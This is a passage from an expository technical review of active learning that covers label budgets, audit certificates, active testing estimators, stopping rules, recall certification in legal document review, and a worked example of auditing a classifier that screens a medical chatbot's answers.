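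Keeping the audit labels out of training gives up useful information. In the interval problem, a mistake found by the audit may be the first positive example from a hidden interval, and the learner can then find both ends by binary search. The user may prefer to add the failed audit's labels to the training data and label a new audit sample.

### Estimating the error with fewer labels

An audit with no mistakes gives an upper bound on the error, but users often want an estimate of the error, or of some other average loss, on a large pool of examples. Active testing chooses which examples to label to make this estimate more precise.

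Many of these methods use the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. It samples examples from the pool without replacement, with probabilities that can change after each label. Let N be the size of the pool, M the total number of labels and Q the probability with which the method chose the m-th example. That example's loss gets the weight

v = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) · (1/((N − m + 1)Q) − 1)

The estimate is the average weighted loss. If the choice is uniform, Q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. When the pool is much larger than the number of labels, the weight is close to 1/(NQ), again proportional to the inverse of the sampling probability.

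The best sampling probabilities are proportional to the losses, so an ideal method for measuring an error rate would sample only mistakes. The user doesn't know where the mistakes are, so in practice a second model, called a surrogate, predicts the labels, and the method samples more often where those predictions indicate that the first model is likely to be wrong.

A good surrogate can greatly reduce the number of labels an audit needs. Suppose a classifier has an error of 0.01 and the surrogate identifies a tenth of the pool that contains all the classifier's mistakes. Sampling only from that tenth gives the same precision as uniform sampling with about one-eleventh as many labels. But if the surrogate is wrong, the sample will miss any mistakes outside that tenth.

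Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, tested this approach on text-classification tasks such as detecting sentiment and hate speech. Their surrogate was a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and it needed no further training. It could be much smaller than the model they were evaluating. For example, they used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to help evaluate one with 70 billion.

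With budgets of up to 400 labels, active testing reduced the squared error of the estimated loss by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. Random sampling would need about 1.5 times as many labels to reach the same error. Active testing performed poorly in one case, which Berrada and colleagues traced to many incorrect labels in the dataset. They also proposed a way to judge an estimate's accuracy from a single run, but its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time. This method has no theoretical guarantee because it treats the weighted losses as independent when they are not.

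*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) describes another approach, which uses labels to improve the surrogate and then estimates the loss over the whole pool from the surrogate's predictions. This can work well with few labels, but any systematic error in the surrogate carries directly into the estimate.

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use predictions without letting their mistakes bias the result. A cheap model labels the entire pool, which gives a predicted loss for every example and a known average, R̃. Whenever the expert labels an example, the method takes the true loss and subtracts

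λ · (predicted loss − R̃)

These corrections average to zero over the whole pool, so the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ. If the predicted losses tend to rise and fall with the true ones, the corrected losses vary less. The best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the uncorrected estimate and the correction. This leaves 19% of the variance at ρ = 0.9 and 75% at ρ = 0.5.

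A poorly chosen λ can increase the variance. When the predicted and true losses vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 reduces the variance if ρ is above 1/2, and λ = 1/2 reduces it if ρ is above 1/4. The method can also estimate λ from the labels as they arrive, which introduces a small bias that disappears as the number of labels grows.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues report more accurate estimates and narrower confidence intervals than existing methods on regression and image-classification tasks. But they prove only that the intervals are asymptotically valid, which doesn't tell the user how many labels are enough. This is a serious problem when errors are rare. A classifier with an error rate of 0.01 makes no mistakes on 100 random examples 37% of the time. The usual interval, based on how much the sampled losses vary, then contains only 0.

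If mistakes may be anywhere, none of these methods can certify a low error with substantially fewer labels than an audit. Suppose each example in a large pool is a mistake with probability ε, independently of the others, and nothing visible distinguishes the mistakes. Whichever M examples the method chooses, the chance that it finds no mistake is (1 − ε)^M. At ε = 0.01, it again needs 299 labels to bring this chance below 0.05. Spacing the labels evenly helps if the mistakes must form a single stretch of the line, but the number needed is still of order 1/ε.

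A surrogate helps when the user has good reason to think it predicts where mistakes are likely. To check that belief, the method also has to label some examples where the surrogate predicts mistakes are unlikely. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues mix a small amount of uniform sampling into their probabilities so that every example can be selected. If a tenth of the labels come from uniform sampling, a full 299-label audit takes about 2,990 labels in total.

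### Asking someone to look for a mistake

A person who can search the data may find a mistake much faster than a random sample would. LARCH, the learner in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, combines CAL with the SEARCH oracle. It starts with a simple class, such as the all-negative classifier alone. Whenever SEARCH returns an example that every remaining classifier gets wrong, LARCH moves to the smallest class in a list of larger ones that fits all the known labels, then uses CAL to choose more examples to label.

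When SEARCH finds no counterexample and CAL has reached the required precision, LARCH stops with a certificate. CAL's labels limit the error to ε in the region where the remaining classifiers disagree. In the region where they agree, they must all be right, because otherwise SEARCH would have returned an example. An audit would have to cover this second region with random labels.

If a human searcher finds a counterexample 90% of the time when one exists, relying on one search leaves a 10% chance of missing it and issuing a false certificate. Two independent searches would reduce this to 1%, but two people using the same search engine may overlook the same examples. An audit doesn't have this problem because its failure probability comes from random sampling.

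A user can combine search with an audit by first asking people to find mistakes, retraining the classifier on what they find, and then auditing the result. The search makes the classifier more likely to pass, but the certificate depends only on the audit.

### Help from a prover the user does not trust

A company selling a classifier may have far more data than the buyer. Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether the company, which they call the prover, can convince a buyer who doesn't trust it that the classifier is good. In their model, the buyer draws some labelled examples and exchanges messages with the prover. A dishonest prover must have only a small chance of persuading the buyer to accept a bad classifier.

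If the class contains a perfect classifier, the buyer can audit the product and doesn't need a proof. Shafer (2026), in the lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, sums this up as "Realizable case is easy". With noisy labels, the buyer may want to know whether the classifier is within ε of the best in the class. The buyer can learn from an audit that its error is about 15%, but not whether another classifier in the class has an error of 5%.

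For thresholds, the prover can show that no other classifier does much better. Suppose it claims that 14% of all examples are positives to the left of 0.4 and another 14% are negatives to the right of 0.6. A threshold that labels any of the left group correctly must have its cut-off below 0.4, so it mislabels the whole right group. Every threshold therefore has an error of at least 14%, and one with 15% error is within a percentage point of the best. The buyer can check both percentages with a random sample.

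Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to a class made of d thresholds side by side. For fixed ε and δ, checking takes about √d labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, whereas learning takes order d. The guarantee is somewhat weaker, because the error can be up to twice the best possible, plus ε. They also construct a class for which checking takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

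The prover can't remove the dependence on ε. Shafer reports that when the labels may be noisy, a buyer who relies on random examples needs at least order √d/ε² of them for every class of VC dimension d. Some protocols reduce only the buyer's computation. In a general protocol from *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), the buyer collects order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² labelled examples, as many as learning requires, and the prover fits a classifier to them.

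Another of Goldwasser and colleagues' protocols lets the prover answer label queries. The buyer arranges the queries so that it already knows the answers to a random subset, which the prover can't identify. The same idea could help a user who outsources labelling. If the user already knows the labels of 299 randomly placed examples among 10,000, and the contractor gets all 299 right, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the contractor's labels are wrong.

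### Checking one answer instead of the whole classifier

An error rate is an average, so even a valid certificate doesn't show that a particular answer is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) ask how a user can trust a model's output on one input. If the user needs only one good answer and can check it, they may not need to know the model's error rate.

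*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies this problem for language models that produce many candidate solutions. A model that uses little compute scores each candidate, and a verifier that uses more, such as a full set of software tests, decides whether it is correct. The search ends when one candidate passes.

If the user knows how a candidate's score relates to its chance of passing, the best strategy is to check only candidates whose chance exceeds some threshold. Suppose generating and scoring a candidate takes 1 unit of work and checking it takes 10. A tenth of the candidates have a high score and a 50% chance of passing, while the rest have a 1% chance. If the user checks only high-scoring candidates, finding one that passes takes an average of 20 candidates and two checks, or 40 units. Checking every candidate would take about 186 units.

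ADAP, an algorithm by Dughmi and colleagues, doesn't need to know these probabilities. It generates progressively larger batches of candidates and checks the highest-scoring ones in each. If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, its expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best strategy with full knowledge.

ADAP performed much better in tests than this bound suggests. The cheapest fixed strategy that, like ADAP, solved every problem cost 2.9 times as much as ADAP on competition mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming. The tests included only problems for which the language model had produced at least one correct solution.

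When the scores are uninformative, finding the first correct answer can be as hard as finding a hidden interval. Dughmi and colleagues measure this difficulty with a version of the star number that counts how many points could each be the only positive one. For intervals this number is infinite, and the total effort can then exceed the minimum possible by a factor proportional to the ratio of checking effort to generation effort. The user can stop with a verified answer once a candidate passes the check, but the search never ends if no candidate is correct.

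## Deciding when to stop and what to accept

Someone who pays experts for labels has to choose a method for selecting examples before the project starts, and later decide whether the resulting classifier is good enough to use. True label complexity can help them choose the method but not decide whether to use the classifier.

The same two decisions arise when the experts judge the output of an AI system. For example, a company might pay doctors to mark a chatbot's medical answers as safe or unsafe, then train a classifier on their verdicts to screen the rest. Answers cost almost nothing to produce, but doctors' time is expensive, so the company wants to show the doctors only the most informative answers and stop collecting verdicts as soon as it can.

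### Choosing a selection method

Hanneke treats true label complexity as a guide to designing algorithms, not as a forecast of how many labels a project needs. He compares it to universal consistency and admissibility. A method is admissible if no other method does at least as well on every problem and better on some. Admissibility helps people decide which methods are worth developing, but it doesn't predict how a method will do on a particular dataset.

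A buyer might object that a gain they can't verify is of little use, because if the company can't tell that its classifier was already accurate after 300 labels, it will keep paying for more. Hanneke replies that a method that needs fewer labels for every target and distribution is still the better choice, even if no one can measure the gain.

This reply is most convincing when the budget is fixed, because the better method then produces a classifier that makes fewer mistakes in use, even if no one measures its error rate. A buyer who wants to stop early benefits only if they also pay for an audit, which a more accurate classifier is more likely to pass.

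The reply also depends on one method being better for every target. The theorem of Balcan and colleagues guarantees only that, for each target, the active learner starts to do better than random labelling at some unknown error level. With 1,000 labels, random labelling may still be better. A buyer choosing between practical methods at that budget has to rely on experiments.

### Stopping rules based on the learner's behaviour

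Hino notes that active learners can't be expected to have a separate labelled set for checking accuracy, because labels are expensive. Most practical stopping rules therefore use only the classifier, the labels already collected and the unlabelled pool. After each batch of labels, the learner computes a number from these and stops when it meets a condition.

*Hitting the Target* (Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues, 2021) compared 13 of these rules on nine datasets, with 30 random splits of each. The table shows five of the rules and their results for support vector machines. The last column gives the correlation between the number each rule computes and the classifier's accuracy.

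| Rule | What it measures | When it stops | Runs in which it stopped | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilizing predictions | Agreement between recent classifiers on a set of unlabelled examples | Agreement reaches 0.99 | 100% | 0.85 |
| Classification change | Predictions that stay the same from one round to the next | No prediction changes | 100% | 0.73 |
| Overall uncertainty | The classifier's uncertainty over the unlabelled pool | Uncertainty falls to 0.01 | 83% | 0.69 |
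| Entropy-MCS | The highest uncertainty on any unlabelled example | Uncertainty falls to 0.01 | 11% | 0.47 |
| Contradictory information | The classifier's confidence in predictions that new labels contradict | The measure falls for three rounds | 100% | 0.08 |

The first two rules usually stopped close to the point where accuracy levelled off. The overall uncertainty rule stopped later, after more labels no longer helped much. The contradictory information rule stopped while accuracy was still rising quickly. The results also depended on the model. With neural networks, the stabilizing predictions rule failed to stop on one dataset.

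Which rule is best depends on what labels and mistakes cost. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues calculate the total cost as

(1 − a)·m·n + j·l

where a is the classifier's accuracy, m the cost of a mistake, n the number of predictions it will make in its lifetime, j the number of labels and l the price of a label. They give two examples:

- **Screening mammograms.** The classifier reads 336,000 images, each mistake costs $10,742 and each label costs $13.60. One percentage point of accuracy is worth about $36 million, the price of 2.65 million labels. The best rules are mostly those that stop late.
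- **Choosing whom to send an advertisement.** The classifier makes 2,000 predictions, each mistake costs $20 and each label costs $1. A percentage point is worth $400, or 400 labels. The two rules that stop when predictions settle do best.

Pullar-Strecker and colleagues use the formula to choose among the stopping rules, based on each rule's average accuracy and label count across their datasets. The choice is good only if the new project resembles those datasets. A user can't use the formula to decide when to stop, because they don't know a.

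*Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) proposed a rule that stops when further labels would cost more than they save. The learner chose half of its labels actively and drew the other half at random. With a realistic stopping rule, this mixture had a very narrow advantage.

### When a region is still undiscovered

Suppose the class allows two intervals and the learner has found the one from 0.4 to 0.6, but not a second one from 0.8 to 0.81. As it narrows down the ends of the first interval, its predictions settle and its uncertainty falls, just as they would if there were no second interval. It can therefore meet the first three conditions in the table while still mislabelling 1% of all examples.

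Stopping rules based on stable predictions are less reliable when the learner has found no positives. If it predicts "negative" everywhere for two rounds in a row, the classification-change rule stops the learner because no prediction has changed. The stabilizing-predictions method uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two classifiers, corrected for chance. If both label everything negative, kappa is zero divided by zero, so the result depends on how the code handles that case.

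The comparison by Pullar-Strecker and colleagues could not expose this last problem because every run began with at least one labelled example of each class. They acknowledge that this isn't possible in practice. They also computed the rules on samples of 1,000 unlabelled examples. A type of failure that makes up 0.1% of cases would be missing from 37% of such samples. (The worked numbers in this section are direct calculations unless the text names a source.)

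Hino remarks that the theoretical basis of many of these rules has not been fully verified. He describes an alternative for A², the noise-tolerant version of CAL. Let ĥ be the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the |Q| labels the learner has requested in the current round. The learner stops when

√(P(h ≠ ĥ)·d/|Q|) < ε

for every classifier h that it hasn't ruled out, where P(h ≠ ĥ) is the fraction of the requested examples on which h and ĥ differ. This rule takes account of every remaining classifier, including those with a second interval. It is therefore much safer than watching a single classifier, but for the all-negative target it again takes order 1/ε labels.

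### What lawyers do

Document review for lawsuits has the most developed practice for deciding when to stop. A party to a case may have to find the relevant documents among hundreds of thousands and hand them to the other side. In technology-assisted review, software learns from the reviewers' decisions and puts the documents most likely to be relevant at the front of the queue. The usual goal is to reach a certain recall, which is the percentage of relevant documents that the reviewers find.

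*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) divides stopping rules into heuristics and certification rules. A heuristic might stop the review when few documents in the latest batch are relevant. A certification rule uses a random sample to give a statistical guarantee. The difference matters in court, where judges have penalized parties for missing the recall they had promised.

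A common test draws a random sample from the unreviewed documents. The percentage of unreviewed documents that are relevant is called elusion. In a version called "accept on zero", the review ends if the sample contains no relevant documents. Otherwise, the sample becomes training data and the review continues until it seems ready for another test.

Lewis and colleagues point out that repeating the test makes it unreliable. Suppose 2% of the unreviewed documents are relevant and each test samples 100 of them. A single test passes 13% of the time. If that share stays at about 2%, the chance that at least one of five tests passes is 51%.

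Checking a recall estimate after every batch causes a similar bias. Suppose every document in a large collection is relevant and the goal is 50% recall. The reviewers set aside a random sample of ten documents and stop when the review has reached five of them. Their average recall is only about 45%, because they stop as soon as the estimate reaches the goal, even when it does so by luck.

Lewis and colleagues correct this with a rule called the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound. Before the review begins, experts label random documents until they have a set number of relevant ones. The reviewers must then continue until they have found a fixed number of these. With 14 relevant documents in the sample, they have to find all 14. To stop before reaching 80% recall, they would have to find all 14 among the first 80% of relevant documents. The probability of this is at most 0.8^14, or 0.044, so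 they can claim at least 80% recall with 95% confidence.

| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Share of the sample found |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

All four rows give the same guarantee of 80% recall. Larger samples let the review stop sooner, which can save more document reviews than the extra sampling adds, because the last relevant documents are usually the hardest to find. In the worst of 100 trials on one category of news stories, Lewis and colleagues found that a sample of 14 led to a total of 152,324 document reviews, in a collection of about 161,000. The worst-case total was lowest with a sample of 129. Requiring the review to find all 14 also means that a single mislabelled document can prolong it greatly.

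Sampling takes a lot of reading when relevant documents are rare. In a category that made up 0.24% of the collection, experts had to read about 410 random documents to find each relevant one, or about 5,700 to collect 14.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labeling the documents a system selects can't put an upper bound on how many relevant ones it missed, so the auditor has to sample the excluded documents. If there are N₀ excluded documents, ruling out m or more missed relevant ones takes on the order of N₀/m labels, even if the auditor chooses adaptively which documents to label and already has labels for every selected document. For 100,000 excluded documents, finding no relevant ones in a random sample of about 3,000 is enough for 95% confidence that the system missed fewer than 100.

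They also warn against confusing the number of missed documents with recall. If 1% of a collection is relevant and an audit shows that the relevant documents the system missed make up at most 0.5% of the collection, it may still have missed half of them.

The experts who label the sample can also introduce errors. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* mentions the bias that arises when reviewers know that earlier reviewers marked every document in the sample irrelevant. Mixing in documents from the selected set would keep reviewers from knowing how each document had been marked. According to *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools*, no recognized body had taken on the certification of tools and protocols for legal review by January 2021, so a buyer could not simply buy an approved procedure.

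### Stopping when the next label isn't worth its price

Some decisions don't require high recall. A patent examiner, for example, can reject an application after finding one earlier invention that anticipates it, even if there are 20 others. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) therefore proposes stopping when the next document is worth less to the decision than it costs to read.

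Suppose a company is about to file for a patent, and its searches so far suggest a 10% chance that an earlier invention exists. If one does, filing would leave the company £10,000 worse off than abandoning the application. Knowing the truth would then be worth 0.1 × £10,000 = £1,000, assuming that wrongly abandoning the application would also be expensive. If an earlier invention exists, the next document has a 1% chance of revealing it, so reading that document is worth at most 1% of £1,000, or £10. The company should stop if reading it costs more.

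In tests on patent searches and medical reviews, this approach generally balanced costs and benefits better than rules based on recall. But the probabilities come from previous searches, so if the new search differs from those, the rule can fail just as a wrong prior can.

*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) also tested two simpler rules that stop once the documents seem to contain enough information for a decision. These rules substantially reduced the reading required, and in most cases led to the same conclusion as all the evidence. That may be enough for a preliminary review, but it doesn't guarantee agreement in any particular case.

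### How experiments measure a saving

Researchers usually measure savings on datasets that already have labels. They hide the labels, let each method request some of them, and test the resulting classifiers on a separate labelled set that doesn't count towards the budget. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues, for example, held out half of every dataset. This is a fair way to compare methods, but someone with a new problem would have to pay for the test labels too.

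In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) tested active learning on three image datasets, where it improved on random labelling by only 1–4%. Other techniques, such as training on altered copies of the images or starting from a pretrained model, improved performance by up to 60%. Some active learning methods still added a small gain when combined with the best of these techniques.

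These percentages refer to average accuracy over a whole run, not to the number of labels saved, which can be quite different. If a classifier's error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of random labels, going from 90% to 91% accuracy takes about 23% more labels. A small gain in accuracy late in a project can therefore be worth many labels.

One of the three datasets had a budget of 20,000 training labels, plus 7,800 labels for validation and testing. Its test set of 6,000 images can measure the accuracy of a single 90%-accurate classifier to within about 0.8 percentage points. Werner and colleagues also repeated each experiment 20 times. A buyer who runs one project with a few hundred test labels has little chance of detecting a gain of this size.

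The buyer also cannot assume that a published gain will carry over. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier comparisons that contradict one another. One found that querying uncertain examples beat random labelling on many datasets, while others found no method that did so consistently. In an early study, random labelling beat most active methods in 89% of the experiments.

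Gonsior and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, covering 4.6 million combinations of dataset, selection method, batch size, model and other settings. They suggest that two surveys with different settings agree only by chance. Even different implementations of the same selection method could give different results. A reported saving is therefore evidence about one set-up, which a buyer can compare with their own.

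Sometimes the choice of which examples to label makes no measurable difference. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) studied a system that finds defects in manufactured products by comparing images with a store of normal ones. When the system makes a mistake, an inspector labels the image and the system updates its store. Choosing the most uncertain images first and choosing at random gave statistically indistinguishable results in all 15 product categories.

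Abbas and colleagues explain that each correction affects the whole system, and that the inspector eventually gets through nearly all the mistakes in either order. But both methods chose only from misclassified images, which the experiment found using the true labels. A real inspector would have to find these images first, and active selection might help with that. The inspector's answers were also simulated.

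Abbas and colleagues measured accuracy on images that the inspector never reviewed, because corrected images go into the store and the system can memorize them.

The same checks apply to any claim that active selection reduces the number of expert judgements of AI outputs needed. A buyer should ask how many test labels the study left out of its count, whether the examples came from real use, and whether real experts labelled them. If experts often disagree about which of two answers is better, part of the measured error comes from that disagreement, and no selection method can remove it.

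### Spending 1,000 labels on a rare failure

Suppose the company with the medical chatbot wants a classifier that flags answers containing a dangerous type of mistake. It has a million past answers, of which about 1,000 (0.1%) contain the mistake, and it can afford 1,000 labels from doctors.

The simplest plan is to use some of the labels for training and the rest for a random audit. The table shows what an audit that finds no mistakes would establish with 95% confidence. The last two columns show the probability that randomly chosen training examples include a failure and the probability that a classifier that never flags anything passes the audit.

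| Training labels | Audit labels | Highest error after a clean audit | Training labels include a failure | Useless classifier passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0% | 37% |
| 300 | 700 | 0.43% | 26% | 50% |
| 500 | 500 | 0.60% | 39% | 61% |
| 700 | 300 | 0.99% | 50% | 74% |
| 900 | 100 | 2.95% | 59% | 90% |

None of these splits can show that the classifier finds the dangerous answers. A useless classifier that never flags anything has an error of only 0.1%, so every bound in the table is true of it. Even proving an error below 0.1% would take 2,995 labels. The certificates would be more informative if the failure affected 5% of answers, because the useless classifier would then almost always fail an audit of 300.

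The company needs to measure recall instead. It should also look for its first examples of failures in user complaints or with a targeted search, since 400 random training labels would have only a 33% chance of including one. It could then divide the budget into 400 labels for training, 300 for answers that the classifier flags and 300 for answers that it doesn't.

Suppose the trained classifier flags 5,000 of the million answers. The doctors label a random 300 of these and find 48 failures, or 16%. The best estimate is that the flagged answers contain 800 failures, and with 95% confidence there are at least about 630.

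The doctors then label 300 of the 995,000 unflagged answers and find no failures. With 95% confidence, the classifier missed at most about 9,900 failures. The company can therefore claim a recall of at least 630/(630 + 9,900), or 6%. Its confidence in this claim is only 90%, because either bound might fail. The certificate is valid but almost useless. To show that the classifier missed fewer than 200 failures, the doctors would have to label about 14,900 unflagged answers and find no failures.

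Outside knowledge can make the same 1,000 labels much more useful. If an earlier, larger study has established that there are about 1,000 failures in total, the 630 in the flagged set imply a recall of at least 63%. The company could then use the labels from the unflagged answers for training, because this bound doesn't depend on them. But if the true rate is 0.2%, there are 2,000 failures and the bound falls to about 32%, so the company would have to state the assumed rate alongside the result.

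These figures apply only to the answers in the pool, so the company will need a new audit sample if it updates the chatbot.

### How to report a saving

A theorem about true label complexity supports a general statement about a method, such as "With noiseless labels and a class of finite VC dimension, this method eventually needs a vanishing fraction of the labels that random selection needs." The company can use this statement only if the theorem covers its method, and most practical methods fall outside the theorem. The company can't use the theorem to quantify its own label saving.

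Experiments support an estimate of how many labels are needed, which should be reported with the set-up and the number of labels used to check it. For example, the company could write, "In 20 runs on this dataset, active selection reached 90% accuracy with an average of 2,000 labels, compared with 2,500 for random selection. We measured accuracy on 6,000 further labels, which these totals exclude." If the company stopped labeling because the predictions had stabilized, it should say so rather than claim that the classifier had reached its target accuracy.

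An audit supports a certificate at a stated ε and δ: "On answers drawn at random from the March logs, the classifier disagrees with our doctors at most 1% of the time, with 95% confidence. We fixed the classifier before drawing the 300 audit answers and found no disagreements." If the purpose is to catch rare failures, the company should also include the lower bound on recall, even if it is only 6%.

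This certificate covers the classifier's accuracy but not how many labels active learning saved, because the company doesn't know how many random selection would have needed. To estimate that, it would have to train a second classifier on randomly selected examples and audit it to the same standard. A fair comparison includes the audit labels in both totals.
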